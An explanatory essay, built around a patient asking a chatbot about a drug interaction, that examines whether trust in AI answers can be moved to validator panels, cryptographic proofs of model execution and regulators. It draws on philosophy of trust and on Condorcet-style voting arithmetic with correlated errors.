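# Can Trust in AI Be Moved to Verification Processes?

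## What does it mean to trust an AI, a process or an institution?

People now ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot judge themselves. One proposed remedy is to add a process that checks the answers. A network of programs might vote on each answer, a proof checker might verify a chain of reasoning line by line, or an auditor with legal powers might inspect the system. Users would then trust the process instead of the model, the trained program that produced the answer. How much this achieves depends on engineering and mathematics, but also on what trust is, which philosophers and sociologists have debated for about forty years.

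Suppose a patient has taken a heart drug for years. Her dentist prescribes an antibiotic, and she asks a chatbot whether she can safely take the two together. The chatbot answers that she can, but she knows no pharmacology and cannot check the answer.

She might believe the reply because of the model's record of answering such questions correctly. She might see a certificate from a panel of validators. A validator is any person, model or program that judges whether to accept an output, and a certificate is the record that a checking process issues when an output passes. Or she might know that a medicines regulator has approved the chatbot for questions like hers.

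### What a record is worth

One such record comes from *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT-5 on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients, asking it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. The study compared the replies with those of UpToDate, a subscription service that checks drugs against a curated database. ChatGPT-5 flagged an average of 7.2 interactions per patient, against 1.1 for UpToDate. Of its 726 alerts, 349 concerned combinations for which UpToDate lists no interaction. Misses matter more than alerts for the patient at home who has received an all-clear, and ChatGPT-5 missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advises doctors to consider changing the treatment.

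These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Ceylan and colleagues treat UpToDate as a comparator, not a gold standard, so a disagreement is not necessarily the model's mistake. The model they tested dates from September 2025, and they could not see which internal version they were using or whether OpenAI changed it during the study. A track record applies to a particular version, and a patient usually can't tell which version she is using.

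Averages also hide how much single replies vary, which matters because a patient gets the result of only one run. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three older and mostly smaller models on 750 scenarios, each reviewed by three pharmacists and run nine times per model. The models were right 82 to 87 percent of the time when picking the interacting drug from two candidates, and 69 to 80 percent of the time when finding the interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. On a third task, judging whether a stated severity was correct for a given pair, the score for consistently reaching the right answer across runs fell to between 31 and 43 percent.

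A certificate from validators and a regulator's approval could fill some of these gaps. The certificate applies to this particular reply, but the approval applies to the product, and the regulator may never have considered her two drugs. She can't inspect the validators' or the regulator's work any better than she can inspect the model, so she has to decide whether to take their word for it.

### Trust and reliance

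The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them, and most later writers start from this distinction. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have wronged them, because they had counted on his habits and not on any good will toward them. People who trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

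*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that philosophers usually quote only the part about betrayal. The middle term, being let down, is worth keeping because it covers failures that few people would call betrayal. A pharmacist who carelessly misreads a label lets the patient down, while one who takes money to stay quiet about a dangerous drug combination betrays the patient. People who run a checking process can fail in either way.

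Baier's other example is a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have to keep buying there, relying on guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish to keep his profits. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. Many designs for checking AI answers work similarly, by making the validator lose money if it is careless. That may be an excellent reason to rely on a validator, but by Baier's test such reliance is not yet trust.

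She also treats trusting as a kind of entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even with good intentions. On this analysis, a validator that applies a fixed rule has much less room to honour or abuse trust than a regulator that decides which risks are acceptable.

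Few philosophers still hold that trust requires good will in particular. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism and expect no good will at all. Karen Jones put responsiveness in its place: a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to come through. For Katherine Hawley, to trust people is to take them to have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. What survives all these revisions is someone who can answer for a failure. Two definitions follow:

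- *Reliance* is acting on the assumption that someone or something will perform, with no moral expectation attached.
- *Trust* is reliance on an agent whom we can hold responsible and who can betray us.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls accounts like this "thick" and arranges the rival accounts from thick to thin by how much moral or emotional weight they give the word "trust". On the thickest accounts, the patient can rely on the chatbot but can't trust it, because it cannot take responsibility for what it produces. She can trust a panel of three pharmacists, because they could betray her. If the panel is three programs, which cannot betray her, she can trust only the people who chose and run them. She can trust a regulator if institutions can be agents, and most thick accounts allow that organisations can be.

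### Thinner accounts, and whether a machine can be trusted

People talk of trusting a car or a rope, and some philosophers think they mean it literally. *Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel 2011) argues that trusting an artifact doesn't always amount to trusting its maker. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire. The car does this, not Honda's employees, so if the driver trusts anything to start the engine, it is the car.

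On Nickel's *entitlement account*, a person who trusts something is willing to stake something she values on its performance, and is committed to two claims: that the performance is worth relying on, and that she is entitled to rely on it. The second claim matters more. Someone who bets on heads has no grounds for anger if the coin lands tails, but annoyance makes sense if the same coin fails to register in a vending machine, because coins are "supposed to" work in vending machines. This entitlement comes in the first instance from what the thing is for, and Nickel distinguishes it from a mere prediction and from a legal or moral right against the manufacturer.

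The patient can trust the chatbot in this thin sense, but how firmly depends on what the chatbot is for. A product that its maker sells as a drug checker supports the expectation, while a general chatbot with a warning against medical use supports it much less. Nickel aims only to show that the attitude exists and makes sense, and leaves open whether it is legitimate "in the deepest sense". His account explains why she would be angry at the machine, but it does not identify anyone who must answer to her.

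In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that trust helps people cope with limited time and attention. To trust something, in his sense, is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. This involves a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform, and a second disposition to deflect questions about the first. Strong enough evidence can still overcome this resistance. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope and telling herself that it will hold does not yet trust it, whereas an experienced climber gives the rope no thought and concentrates on the rock.

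Nguyen's best evidence comes from his own car accident, in which another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards, his opinion of other drivers' intentions hadn't changed, and he relied on them as much as before because he still had to drive. But he could not stop watching them. An account of trust as belief in other people's good will has trouble explaining what he had lost. Nguyen treats the unquestioning attitude as one kind of trust and leaves room for the thick kind as well.

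The attitude concerns particular cases, so a person can hold it despite having many general doubts. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who publishes on how memory fails but trusts her own memory, in that she never questions her recollection of breakfast. Likewise, a patient who says that chatbots make things up still trusts the chatbot in Nguyen's sense if she takes both tablets without questioning its advice.

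This is a problem for certificates, because a green tick beside the reply can lead the patient to stop asking questions whether or not the panel is any good. Nguyen worries about this kind of openness. In his view, people who let Google Search direct their attention have handed over part of their thinking to modules from thousands of sources, which engineers can change without the user noticing. He calls people technologically gullible if they let such technology into their thinking too readily.

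Koskinen separates two questions that tend to get merged in the dispute over machines. The first is about *felt trust*, whether a person can have an attitude toward an instrument that goes beyond reliance. Nguyen makes a good case that a person can. The second is whether the person is justified in relying on the instrument, and evidence about climbers' feelings doesn't bear on that.

Studies of AI often do not measure trust itself. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise research that equates programmers' trust with how often they accept generated code. People accept output for many reasons, including time pressure, and many programmers use these tools despite doubting them. Baltes and colleagues also borrow a distinction from philosophy that matters for certificates. Trust is *justified* when it rests on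 good evidence, and *well-grounded* when it matches how trustworthy the other party is. Someone who reads convincing but forged performance reports has justified trust that is not well-grounded, while someone who trusts a reliable party on a guess has well-grounded trust that is not justified. A patient who believes a professional-looking certificate from a bad panel also has justified trust that is not well-grounded, and she can do little about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that trust must also be *plausible*, meaning that the conditions for it exist at all. On thick accounts of trust, trust in a machine is not plausible.

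### Confidence

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), instead distinguishes confidence from trust by whether a person considers alternatives. Someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon, and without weighing the matter, is confident. Someone who buys a used car or hires a babysitter is trusting, because she knows that she could decline and that she may come to regret her choice. The distinction does not depend on probability. After a failure, people who were confident blame something outside themselves, while people who trusted regret their own choice.

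For Luhmann, *confidence* is a settled expectation that a system will work as usual, held without weighing alternatives. His "trust" is thinner than the thick sense because it depends on choice, not responsibility. A patient who asks the chatbot when she could have phoned a pharmacist has trusted it in Luhmann's sense, but by Baier's test she has only relied on it. The unquestioning attitude that Nguyen calls trust often looks more like Luhmann's confidence.

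The same act can involve either trust or confidence. In Luhmann's example, one person treats seeing a doctor as a risky choice, while another has confidence in the medical system and sees no alternative. Elections may turn confidence in politics into trust, at least for people whose party wins, but that trust becomes confidence again when voters conclude that the ballot changes nothing. Checking processes could likewise move patients from trust to confidence. If every pharmacy, hospital and phone used the same certified drug checker, a patient would have no alternative, so her calm use of it would be poor evidence that she trusts it. Nickel makes this point about an electronic voting system in the United Arab Emirates, where one researcher took the absence of recount requests as perhaps the clearest sign of voters' trust. Nickel replies that people can acquiesce in a system they can hardly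 avoid while only grudgingly tolerating it and feeling a strong sense of risk.

Engineers designed blockchains to replace trust altogether. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central keeper, and enthusiasts call it "trustless". De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, argue that cryptography, mathematics and financial incentives produce confidence that the procedure will run as specified. But this confidence holds only while the people who maintain the network don't collude against its users, so users still have to trust those people. Similarly, a patient who sees a panel's certificate can be confident that the votes were counted correctly and still need to trust the people who picked the voters.

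### Dependence and authority

*Epistemic dependence* is holding a belief when someone else has the evidence or reasoning that supports it. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, explain it with an example from the philosopher John Hardwig, who went on to argue that much knowledge depends on trust. Hardwig believed various things about the causes of lung cancer and of inflation. He lacked the expertise to assess the evidence, and even with that expertise he would have needed more than a lifetime to gather it all. Critics answer that such a person still has indirect evidence, because several sources agree, the informant seems sincere and competent, and experts in the field have made accurate predictions before.

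The patient's three grounds are all indirect in this way. None of them contains anything about what the antibiotic does to the heart drug in her body. Her dependence is also *opaque*, Koskinen's term for cases where a person lacks the expertise to check even if she had the time. Many AI systems are opaque even to experts, because the computation is too fast and complex for anyone to follow. A pharmacist can still check the answer against a reference work, but she can't check how the model arrived at it.

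An *epistemic authority* is a source whose word people take in place of their own judgement on a question. People can also depend on a source to a lesser degree. A pharmacist who treats the chatbot's reply as one hint among several depends on it slightly and grants it no authority. The patient who reads the reply and takes both tablets grants it full authority on the point, although philosophers dispute whether an AI can properly be an epistemic authority. De Filippi and colleagues cite a definition of "algorithmic authority" in which algorithms both direct what people do and verify information, where people once relied on human authority alone. In the drug case, the chatbot directs what the patient does, and a panel of programs would verify the information.

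Being believed is different from having the authority to decide. Millions of people may believe a chatbot that no one has given the right to decide anything. A medicines regulator can bar a product from sale even if half the country thinks the regulator is wrong.

### Three questions in one proposal

The proposal to move trust from models to checking processes therefore bundles together three separate questions:

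1. Is the answer more often right?
2. On whom does the user now depend?
3. Who is entitled to settle the matter?

A change can improve matters on one of these and leave the others where they were, or make them worse.

| Change | More often right? | On whom does the patient depend? | Who may settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker releases a better model | Yes | The maker, as before | No one new |
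| A panel certifies each answer | Only if the panel catches errors that the model makes | The maker, the validators, and whoever chose them and set the voting rule | No one new, unless a law, a contract or the patient grants the panel that standing |
| A regulator approves the model | Not through the approval itself, since the same model gives the same answers | The maker, the regulator, and the testers whose work the regulator uses | The regulator, on whether the maker may sell the product for this use |

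Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 "safe" replies are wrong, and that the panel rejects 6 of those and none of the good ones. The panel then certifies 94 replies, 4 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 percent among all "safe" replies to a little over 4 percent among certified ones. On the first question, the patient is better off. On the second, she now depends on the panel as well as everyone she depended on before, because the model still wrote the reply. On the third, nothing has changed. If she receives one of the four wrong replies and falls ill, the maker can point to the certificate, the panel's operators can point to their rule, and it may be that no one has undertaken to answer to her. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes engineers as people who "stand behind" the things that users rely on directly, but a certificate can reduce the error rate without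 anyone standing behind it.

The regulator's case can run the other way. Imagine that it withdraws approval from the most accurate drug checker on the market because the maker refused an inspection. Patients move to a product that is wrong more often. The regulator was nonetheless entitled to act, and it can hold the second maker to account in a way that it could not hold the first. (Approval can also raise accuracy indirectly, if makers improve their products to obtain it.)

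The comparison with UpToDate gives a real example of the gap between the first question and the third. In 349 of its alerts, ChatGPT-5 reported a serious interaction where UpToDate listed none. A hospital could settle what its doctors do in such cases by having them follow UpToDate's rating, but that wouldn't establish which of the two was right about the drugs.

Nickel argues that the patient should care about her grounds for believing the drug checker is reliable, even if it is. This answers an old objection from Plato's *Meno*, that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as surely as one who can justify the belief. Nickel's first reason is that beliefs without good grounds are easily lost, so a patient who trusts a sound product only because her friends do may abandon it after one mistaken horror story. The second is that people who make important decisions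 deserve relevant information in a form they can use.

On the first answer, a certificate from a bad panel would also make misplaced trust harder to shake. So the quality of the grounds matters, and Nickel names two kinds that an ordinary user can grasp without statistics. One is evidence that the maker will face an effective penalty for failure, and the other is evidence that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their reputations on the product. A regulator that can fine the maker or withdraw the product supplies the first kind, and a panel of pharmacists who sign their names supplies the second. A panel of anonymous programs supplies neither by itself, so the patient would need some other reason to think that its agreement means the drugs are safe.

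## How do validator networks check an AI answer, and what does a certificate show?

Mira Network markets agreement among AI programs as a reason to believe an answer. Aroha Labs, a San Francisco company, develops the network and launched its main version in September 2025, according to IQ.wiki. The cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reports that the network splits an AI's output into claims, independent verifiers assess each claim, and the customer receives a signed certificate. Verifiers also stake money, which they risk losing if they keep deviating from the consensus.

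Suppose the patient's chatbot sends this reply through such a network before she sees it: "Yes, you can take both. The antibiotic does not change how your body breaks down the heart drug, and a one-week course is safe at normal doses."

### Splitting the reply into claims

Mira calls its first step "binarization". blocmates' *Mira Network* (2025), an article whose publisher discloses that some of its team are involved with Mira, illustrates it with a sentence about football: Arsenal is a London club that has won three Champions League titles. The network turns this into one claim about where the club is and another about how many titles it has won, so that validators can accept the location and reject the titles. The patient's reply might become:

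1. A patient can take the antibiotic and the heart drug together.
2. The antibiotic does not change how the body breaks down the heart drug.
3. A one-week course of the antibiotic is safe at normal doses.

Somebody had to decide how the splitting program words these claims. The chatbot's remark about a one-week course could refer to the antibiotic alone or to the antibiotic combined with the heart drug. If the program picks the first reading, every validator can correctly accept the claim while the patient assumes the certificate covers the combination. "Safe" could also mean either that the drugs do not interact at all or that any interaction is too mild for a doctor to step in.

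Splitting an answer into claims can also hide context and omissions from validators. Blocmates explains that Mira scatters the claims to protect privacy, so no validator sees the whole text. If the patient mentioned her kidney disease in another sentence, a validator that receives only the claim about normal doses can't take it into account. And if the chatbot left out a warning, validators have no claim to check. In Ceylan and colleagues' study, validators who checked only the interactions that ChatGPT-5 listed could not have caught the ones it missed.

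### Choosing the validators and the rule

The network next sends each claim to several nodes, computers that each run a model. Mira Network's *Mira Console Documentation* names GPT-4 and Claude among the models it uses. Mira planned to begin with node operators it selected itself and open the network gradually. Blocmates reports that in the early stage, several copies of the same model may process each request, which helps Mira identify operators who skip the work. Agreement among these copies doesn't give the patient a second opinion about her drugs, because they are all the same model.

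A *consensus rule* then combines the separate judgements into one verdict. According to CoinDesk, Mira's client sets the threshold. The client here is the chatbot's operator, not the patient. A strict rule is probably better for the patient, because she can phone a pharmacist if a correct answer is rejected, but a wrong answer that is accepted could put her in hospital. The operator may prefer a looser rule, because rejections annoy users.

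Other designs give some votes more weight than others. In *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), programs, language models and human experts all vote, and the votes of those who stake more money count for more. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives specialised critics a veto and contrasts this with consensus among models. A rule that demands unanimity already gives every validator a veto, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The paper's design also gives each critic a separate job, with acceptance criteria that the system fixes in advance.

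Huang and colleagues also ask validators to check the reasoning behind an answer. They imagine two models that calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. Both get the correct score of 2. One model reads in the notes that he has high blood pressure, while the other infers it from a kidney test and makes three further mistakes that happen not to change the score. A panel that votes only on the score would pass both models.

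Passing both is fine for this man, because both scores are right. It is a serious problem for a hospital choosing a model, because the careless one will give the wrong score for a patient with high blood pressure and a normal kidney test. Checking the reasoning helps the hospital choose, but only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

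### What the certificate contains

The signature on a certificate shows that the network issued it and that nobody has altered it since. According to blocmates, the certificate also carries verification details from each node. The sample response in Mira Network's *Quickstart*, a guide for developers, has much less detail. A developer submits "The Earth orbits the Sun" and gets back the claim, the assessment "TRUE", a consensus answer of "A" and a count of the tokens used. The sample doesn't list which models voted, how they split, what threshold applied or what evidence they had.

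So if the patient's app displays a tick based on such a response, she learns that some set of models accepted some wording of the reply under some rule. To conclude that the drugs are safe together, she would need to know how often panels like this one accept false claims.

### Naik's test

The early evidence on that question comes from *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 78 question-and-answer items for India's Civil Services examination. A typical item lists a few statements about a public institution and asks which are correct. Two experts set the reference answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. By this standard, 57 items were right and 21 were wrong.

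Each question then went to three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered with a single letter, without seeing the others' responses. An item passed only if all the models on the panel agreed.

| Panel | Items passed | Wrong items among them | Precision (share of passed items that were right) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 78 | 21 | 73.1% | not reported |
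| Two models | 49 | 3 | 93.9% | 83.5–97.9% |
| Three models | 45 | 2 | 95.6% | 85.2–98.8% |

(The counts for two models follow from the precision and F1 scores that Naik reports. F1 combines precision with the share of right items that pass.)

The three-model panel rejected 33 of the 78 items, or 42 percent. Naik's breakdown lists 14 of these as rightly rejected and 19 as wrongly rejected, but he seems to have swapped the two numbers. The panel passed 43 of the 57 right items, so it must have rejected the other 14. It therefore caught 19 of the 21 wrong items but also rejected about a quarter of the right ones. When Naik relaxed the rule to two votes out of three, precision fell to 86.9 percent, so about 13 in 100 passed items were wrong instead of 4 or 5. A bare "TRUE" would not show which rule the panel had used.

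The 73.1 percent in the table is the accuracy of the unchecked generator, and Naik reports no results for a single validator. One outside model might have delivered most of the gain. Claude also helped validate the items it had generated, so a pair that included Claude provided only one outside opinion. The third model added little. If both models in the pair were also in the trio, adding the third removed one more wrong item and three more right ones. Naik found no significant difference between the two-model and three-model panels (p = 0.265).

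With only 78 cases, the interval for three models runs from about 1 to 15 wrong items per 100 passed. Even 15 would be a clear improvement on 27, so the test is decent evidence that the panel filtered out errors on these questions, but weak evidence for any particular error rate. All three models also date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

The question format limits the result further. Naik used multiple-choice questions because models phrase longer answers so differently that a program can't easily compare them. Some of his questions had eight options, whereas Mira's claims have two. Three models guessing at random would all pick the same answer one time in 64 with eight options, and one time in four with two. Real models don't guess at random, but they can more easily agree by accident on a yes-or-no claim, so precision on exam questions may not carry over to Mira's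 claims. Naik also notes that some models had to choose an option when none was correct.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each certified claim has a 4.4 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 20 percent chance of containing at least one error. With twenty claims, the chance is almost 60 percent. Naik uses this arithmetic to show how errors build up over a chain of reasoning, but it applies equally to a certificate that covers many claims.

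Naik also has an interest in the outcome. CoinDesk names him as a co-founder of Mira, and IQ.wiki lists him as an author of its whitepaper with Sidhartha Doddipalli and Karan Sirdesai, the two people he thanks for advice on the 2024 paper. The paper gives no affiliation. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, has promoted Mira as cutting errors by 90 percent and reaching 96 percent accuracy. The accuracy figure is close to Naik's, but his error rate fell by 84 percent, and only among the items that passed. His interest in Mira doesn't make his numbers wrong, but it makes a larger, independent test more valuable, ideally one that also measures how often the validators make the same mistakes.

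### Checking that the named model ran

A panel's vote is worth little if the nodes didn't run the models they advertise. An operator who charges for a large model can save money by secretly running a small one. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) call this a model downgrade attack in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*. In their example, a customer pays for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but the node serves replies from one with 8 billion. If the small model's replies look good enough, a panel that judges only the replies won't notice.

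A second family of checks deals with this. In symbols, these checks aim to establish that

$$r = F_\theta(q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $F_\theta$ is the model with its particular parameters $\theta$, and $r$ is the reply. There are three main ways to do it.

**Zero-knowledge proofs.** The operator translates the model's computation into a very long list of arithmetic constraints and produces a short proof that this question and this reply satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters, so a company can keep its model secret. Producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a proving time of just under 15 minutes for a full pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. With another tool, proofs for an 8-billion-parameter model took 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one), or over four hours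 for a 100-token reply.

Xia and colleagues score this method as needing no trusted parties, only mathematics, which is slightly generous. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which applies such proofs to software audits, notes that a verifier still has to trust that the cryptography is sound and that the proof is linked to what it claims to cover. For example, a valid proof about last year's version of a drug checker doesn't help a patient using this year's version. Some proof systems also need a one-time setup ceremony, and users have to trust whoever runs it to do so honestly.

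**Secure hardware.** Some chips contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner cannot tamper with through software. The chip runs the model there and signs a statement identifying the program that ran. According to Chan and colleagues, this adds about 15 percent to the running time on Nvidia's H100 chips, which makes it practical for a chatbot. Users have to trust the manufacturer and hope nobody has broken the chip. Researchers have broken earlier designs with side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Xia and colleagues find that industry uses this method more than the others, and they worry that industry is settling on the weakest of the guarantees by default.

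Blockchains normally check a computation by having every node re-execute it. *AZR* (2026) explains that this is infeasible for AI because even a modest model would exceed an Ethereum block's computing limit many times over. So designers have only some nodes repeat the work, and only some of the time.

In the "optimistic" version, a reply is accepted unless someone reruns the model and objects. This adds almost no overhead to an unchallenged reply and requires only one honest challenger who is watching. Chan and colleagues give seven days as the typical window for objections, and the patient would have finished her antibiotics by the end of it.

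*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gets a faster result by assigning each reply to randomly sampled validators. A model writes its reply one token at a time, but a validator that already has the complete reply can process it in one pass. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1 percent of the computation needed to write the reply. Their scheme assumes that most validators in the network as a whole are honest. If dishonest validators dominate a sample, a participant can appeal to a new sample.

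Different chips round numbers differently, so two honest runs of the same model can disagree slightly, which complicates re-execution. Wang and colleagues measure how much honest runs differ and accept anything within that range. *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) instead requires every node to use the same software and numerical precision, and assumes that the outputs will then match exactly. Its prototype caught every tampered record without a false alarm. Wang and colleagues consider exact matching infeasible across mixed hardware, and they are probably right for an open network, where operators use whatever machines they own. But if the accepted range is too wide, a compressed version of the model that is cheaper to run could pass the check.

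Storage is less of an obstacle. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) compresses the record a checker needs to 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the raw data, and reports no false positives or negatives in its tests.

A harder limit on re-execution is that the checker needs a copy of the model. Jimenez and colleagues assume that every participating node can download the parameters. That works for open models such as Llama, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of GPT-4 and Claude, both named in Mira's documentation, private, so outsiders cannot rerun those models exactly. Unless the companies supply zero-knowledge proofs or run the models on secure hardware, the network has to rely on the companies' own statements about which model answered.

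(Commercial interests run through this literature too. Chan and colleagues all work for DGrid AI, and several of Wang's co-authors work for Gradient. The performance results in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* come from simulations.)

### A valid proof of a false answer

Suppose one of these methods works perfectly and adds no overhead. The patient asks her question, and the model replies that the drugs are safe together when they actually interact dangerously. The operator ran exactly the advertised model on exactly her question, so $r = F_\theta(q)$ holds and the proof is valid, but the equation doesn't test whether the answer is true. projectvail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* treats verifiability, meaning proof that an output came from the claimed model, as a separate requirement from accuracy.

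The model's wrong answer would pass the check, but if a pharmacist at the company noticed the mistake and corrected the reply before it reached the patient, the corrected reply would fail because the model did not produce it.

| Check | Origin: where did it come from? | Faithful execution: did the named model produce this reply to this question? | Agreement: did separate models accept it? | Truth: is it right? |
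|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a certificate | Shows which network issued the certificate | No | Only that the network reports agreement | No |
| Panel vote | No | No | Yes, if the nodes ran different models as advertised | Some evidence, depending on the panel's record with similar claims |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows which model produced the reply | Yes, if the cryptography is sound and the proof covers the right model | No | No |
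| Secure hardware | Shows which program produced the reply | Yes, if the manufacturer is honest and the chip is intact | No | No |
| Re-execution | Supports the operator's statement of which model ran | Yes, within the tolerance, if enough checkers are honest | Only that the same model gives the same result again | No |

The two families work best together. A panel vote gives the patient some evidence about her drugs, and proofs of execution can show that the three votes came from three different models rather than one cheap model under three names. Proof checkers can establish more than either for statements in mathematics and code, but they cannot establish whether an antibiotic is safe with a heart drug.

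Regulators face the same gap on a larger scale, since many of them want to verify what AI companies say about their products without demanding access to secret models. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) examine the cryptographic and statistical methods researchers have developed for this. They argue that the methods share unexamined assumptions about how to turn a messy governance problem into something a computer can represent. They think the resulting fallacies create loopholes that dishonest companies can exploit, which leads people to trust the verification process when they shouldn't.

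For example, a regulator might want to know whether the drug checker is safe for patients. No proof can cover that question directly, so an engineer replaces it with one that a proof can cover, such as whether a particular model scored at least 95 percent on a particular set of questions. The company can then prove that the model reached that score, even if the questions were easy and left out people with kidney disease.

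Engineers can partly answer Paris and colleagues by stating their assumptions openly. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* states who must be trusted for its audit method to work and excludes attacks on the computer that runs the audit. A regulator who reads these assumptions knows which risks to cover by other means. But they concern whether the proof is sound, and the drug checker's problem began earlier, when someone chose what to prove. Paris and colleagues want the field to draw on other disciplines and develop non-technical verification alongside the technical kind. For the drug checker, that might mean having pharmacists from outside the company write the test questions.

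## When does agreement among AI validators make an answer more likely to be right?

Suppose all three validators on the patient's panel accept the claim that she can take the antibiotic with her heart drug. How much this should reassure her depends on how often each validator is right and how often they are wrong together. The panel's designers can estimate each validator's accuracy by testing the models one at a time. Shared errors are harder to measure, and whether the second and third votes are worth having depends on how common those errors are.

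### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in France in 1785. The theorem concerns a group that settles a question with one right and one wrong answer by majority vote. It has two conditions:

1. *Competence*: each voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.
2. *Independence*: learning that one voter is right or wrong tells an observer nothing about whether the others are.

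When both conditions hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

Take three independent validators, each right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

If three validators are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. This rises to 94.2 percent with five validators and 98.0 percent with nine. If each validator is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time, which is worse than a single validator.

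A unanimity rule is even more accurate on the questions it settles. All three validators are right 51.2 percent of the time and all three are wrong 0.8 percent of the time, so they agree on 52 percent of questions. When they agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time, but the panel reaches no verdict on the other 48 percent of questions.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the AI company Lyzr that runs each small task several times and takes the most common result. They calculate that if each run is wrong 5 percent of the time, a vote among five is wrong only 0.11 percent of the time. The calculation assumes independent errors, which they justify by using different random seeds and sampling temperatures, settings that make a model's output vary from run to run. They also analyse what happens when the assumption is relaxed.

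Varying the output may not be enough, because a 5 percent error rate can arise in two ways. If a model has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake each time it answers a question, a vote among five runs will remove nearly all the mistakes. But if the model has learned something false that affects 5 questions in every 100, all five runs will give the same wrong answers to those questions, and the vote will still be wrong 5 percent of the time.

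Real models seem closer to the second case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from one model and 0.42 across different models of similar accuracy, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they coincide completely. Asking the same model again therefore gives much less new information than asking a different one, though the errors of different models are still correlated.

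### Jurors who share the same evidence

Validators that vote without seeing one another's answers can still make related errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise. Votes that do not influence each other can have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or a hot and noisy room. For language models, the most obvious common cause is the text they learned from.

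Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how one common cause affects Condorcet's theorem. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors adds no evidence, and a large jury is not almost certain to acquit, as it would be if the theorem applied.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth therefore affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. They then imagine an ideal observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could without knowing the truth. They assume that each juror has a better than even chance of voting as this observer would, and that jurors misinterpret the evidence independently of one another.

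As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer's verdict, which is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. So the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors can't raise it above that limit.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the evidence points to the right answer on 90 questions in 100, and each validator interprets the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time. A single validator is then right on 74 percent of questions. It reads good evidence correctly on 72 percent, and on another 2 percent it misreads misleading evidence and gets the right answer by luck.

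| Number of validators | Majority right, if errors are independent | Majority right, if validators share evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 81.7% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

In this example, a panel of three loses very little accuracy to shared evidence. The loss grows with the size of the panel, so a panel of nine falls further short of the accuracy the theorem predicts.

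Unanimity doesn't remove the limit. In this example, if a claim was as likely to be true as false before the vote, unanimous acceptance by an unlimited number of validators would still leave a 10 percent chance that it is false. Dietrich and List conclude that if the evidence is weak enough, even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

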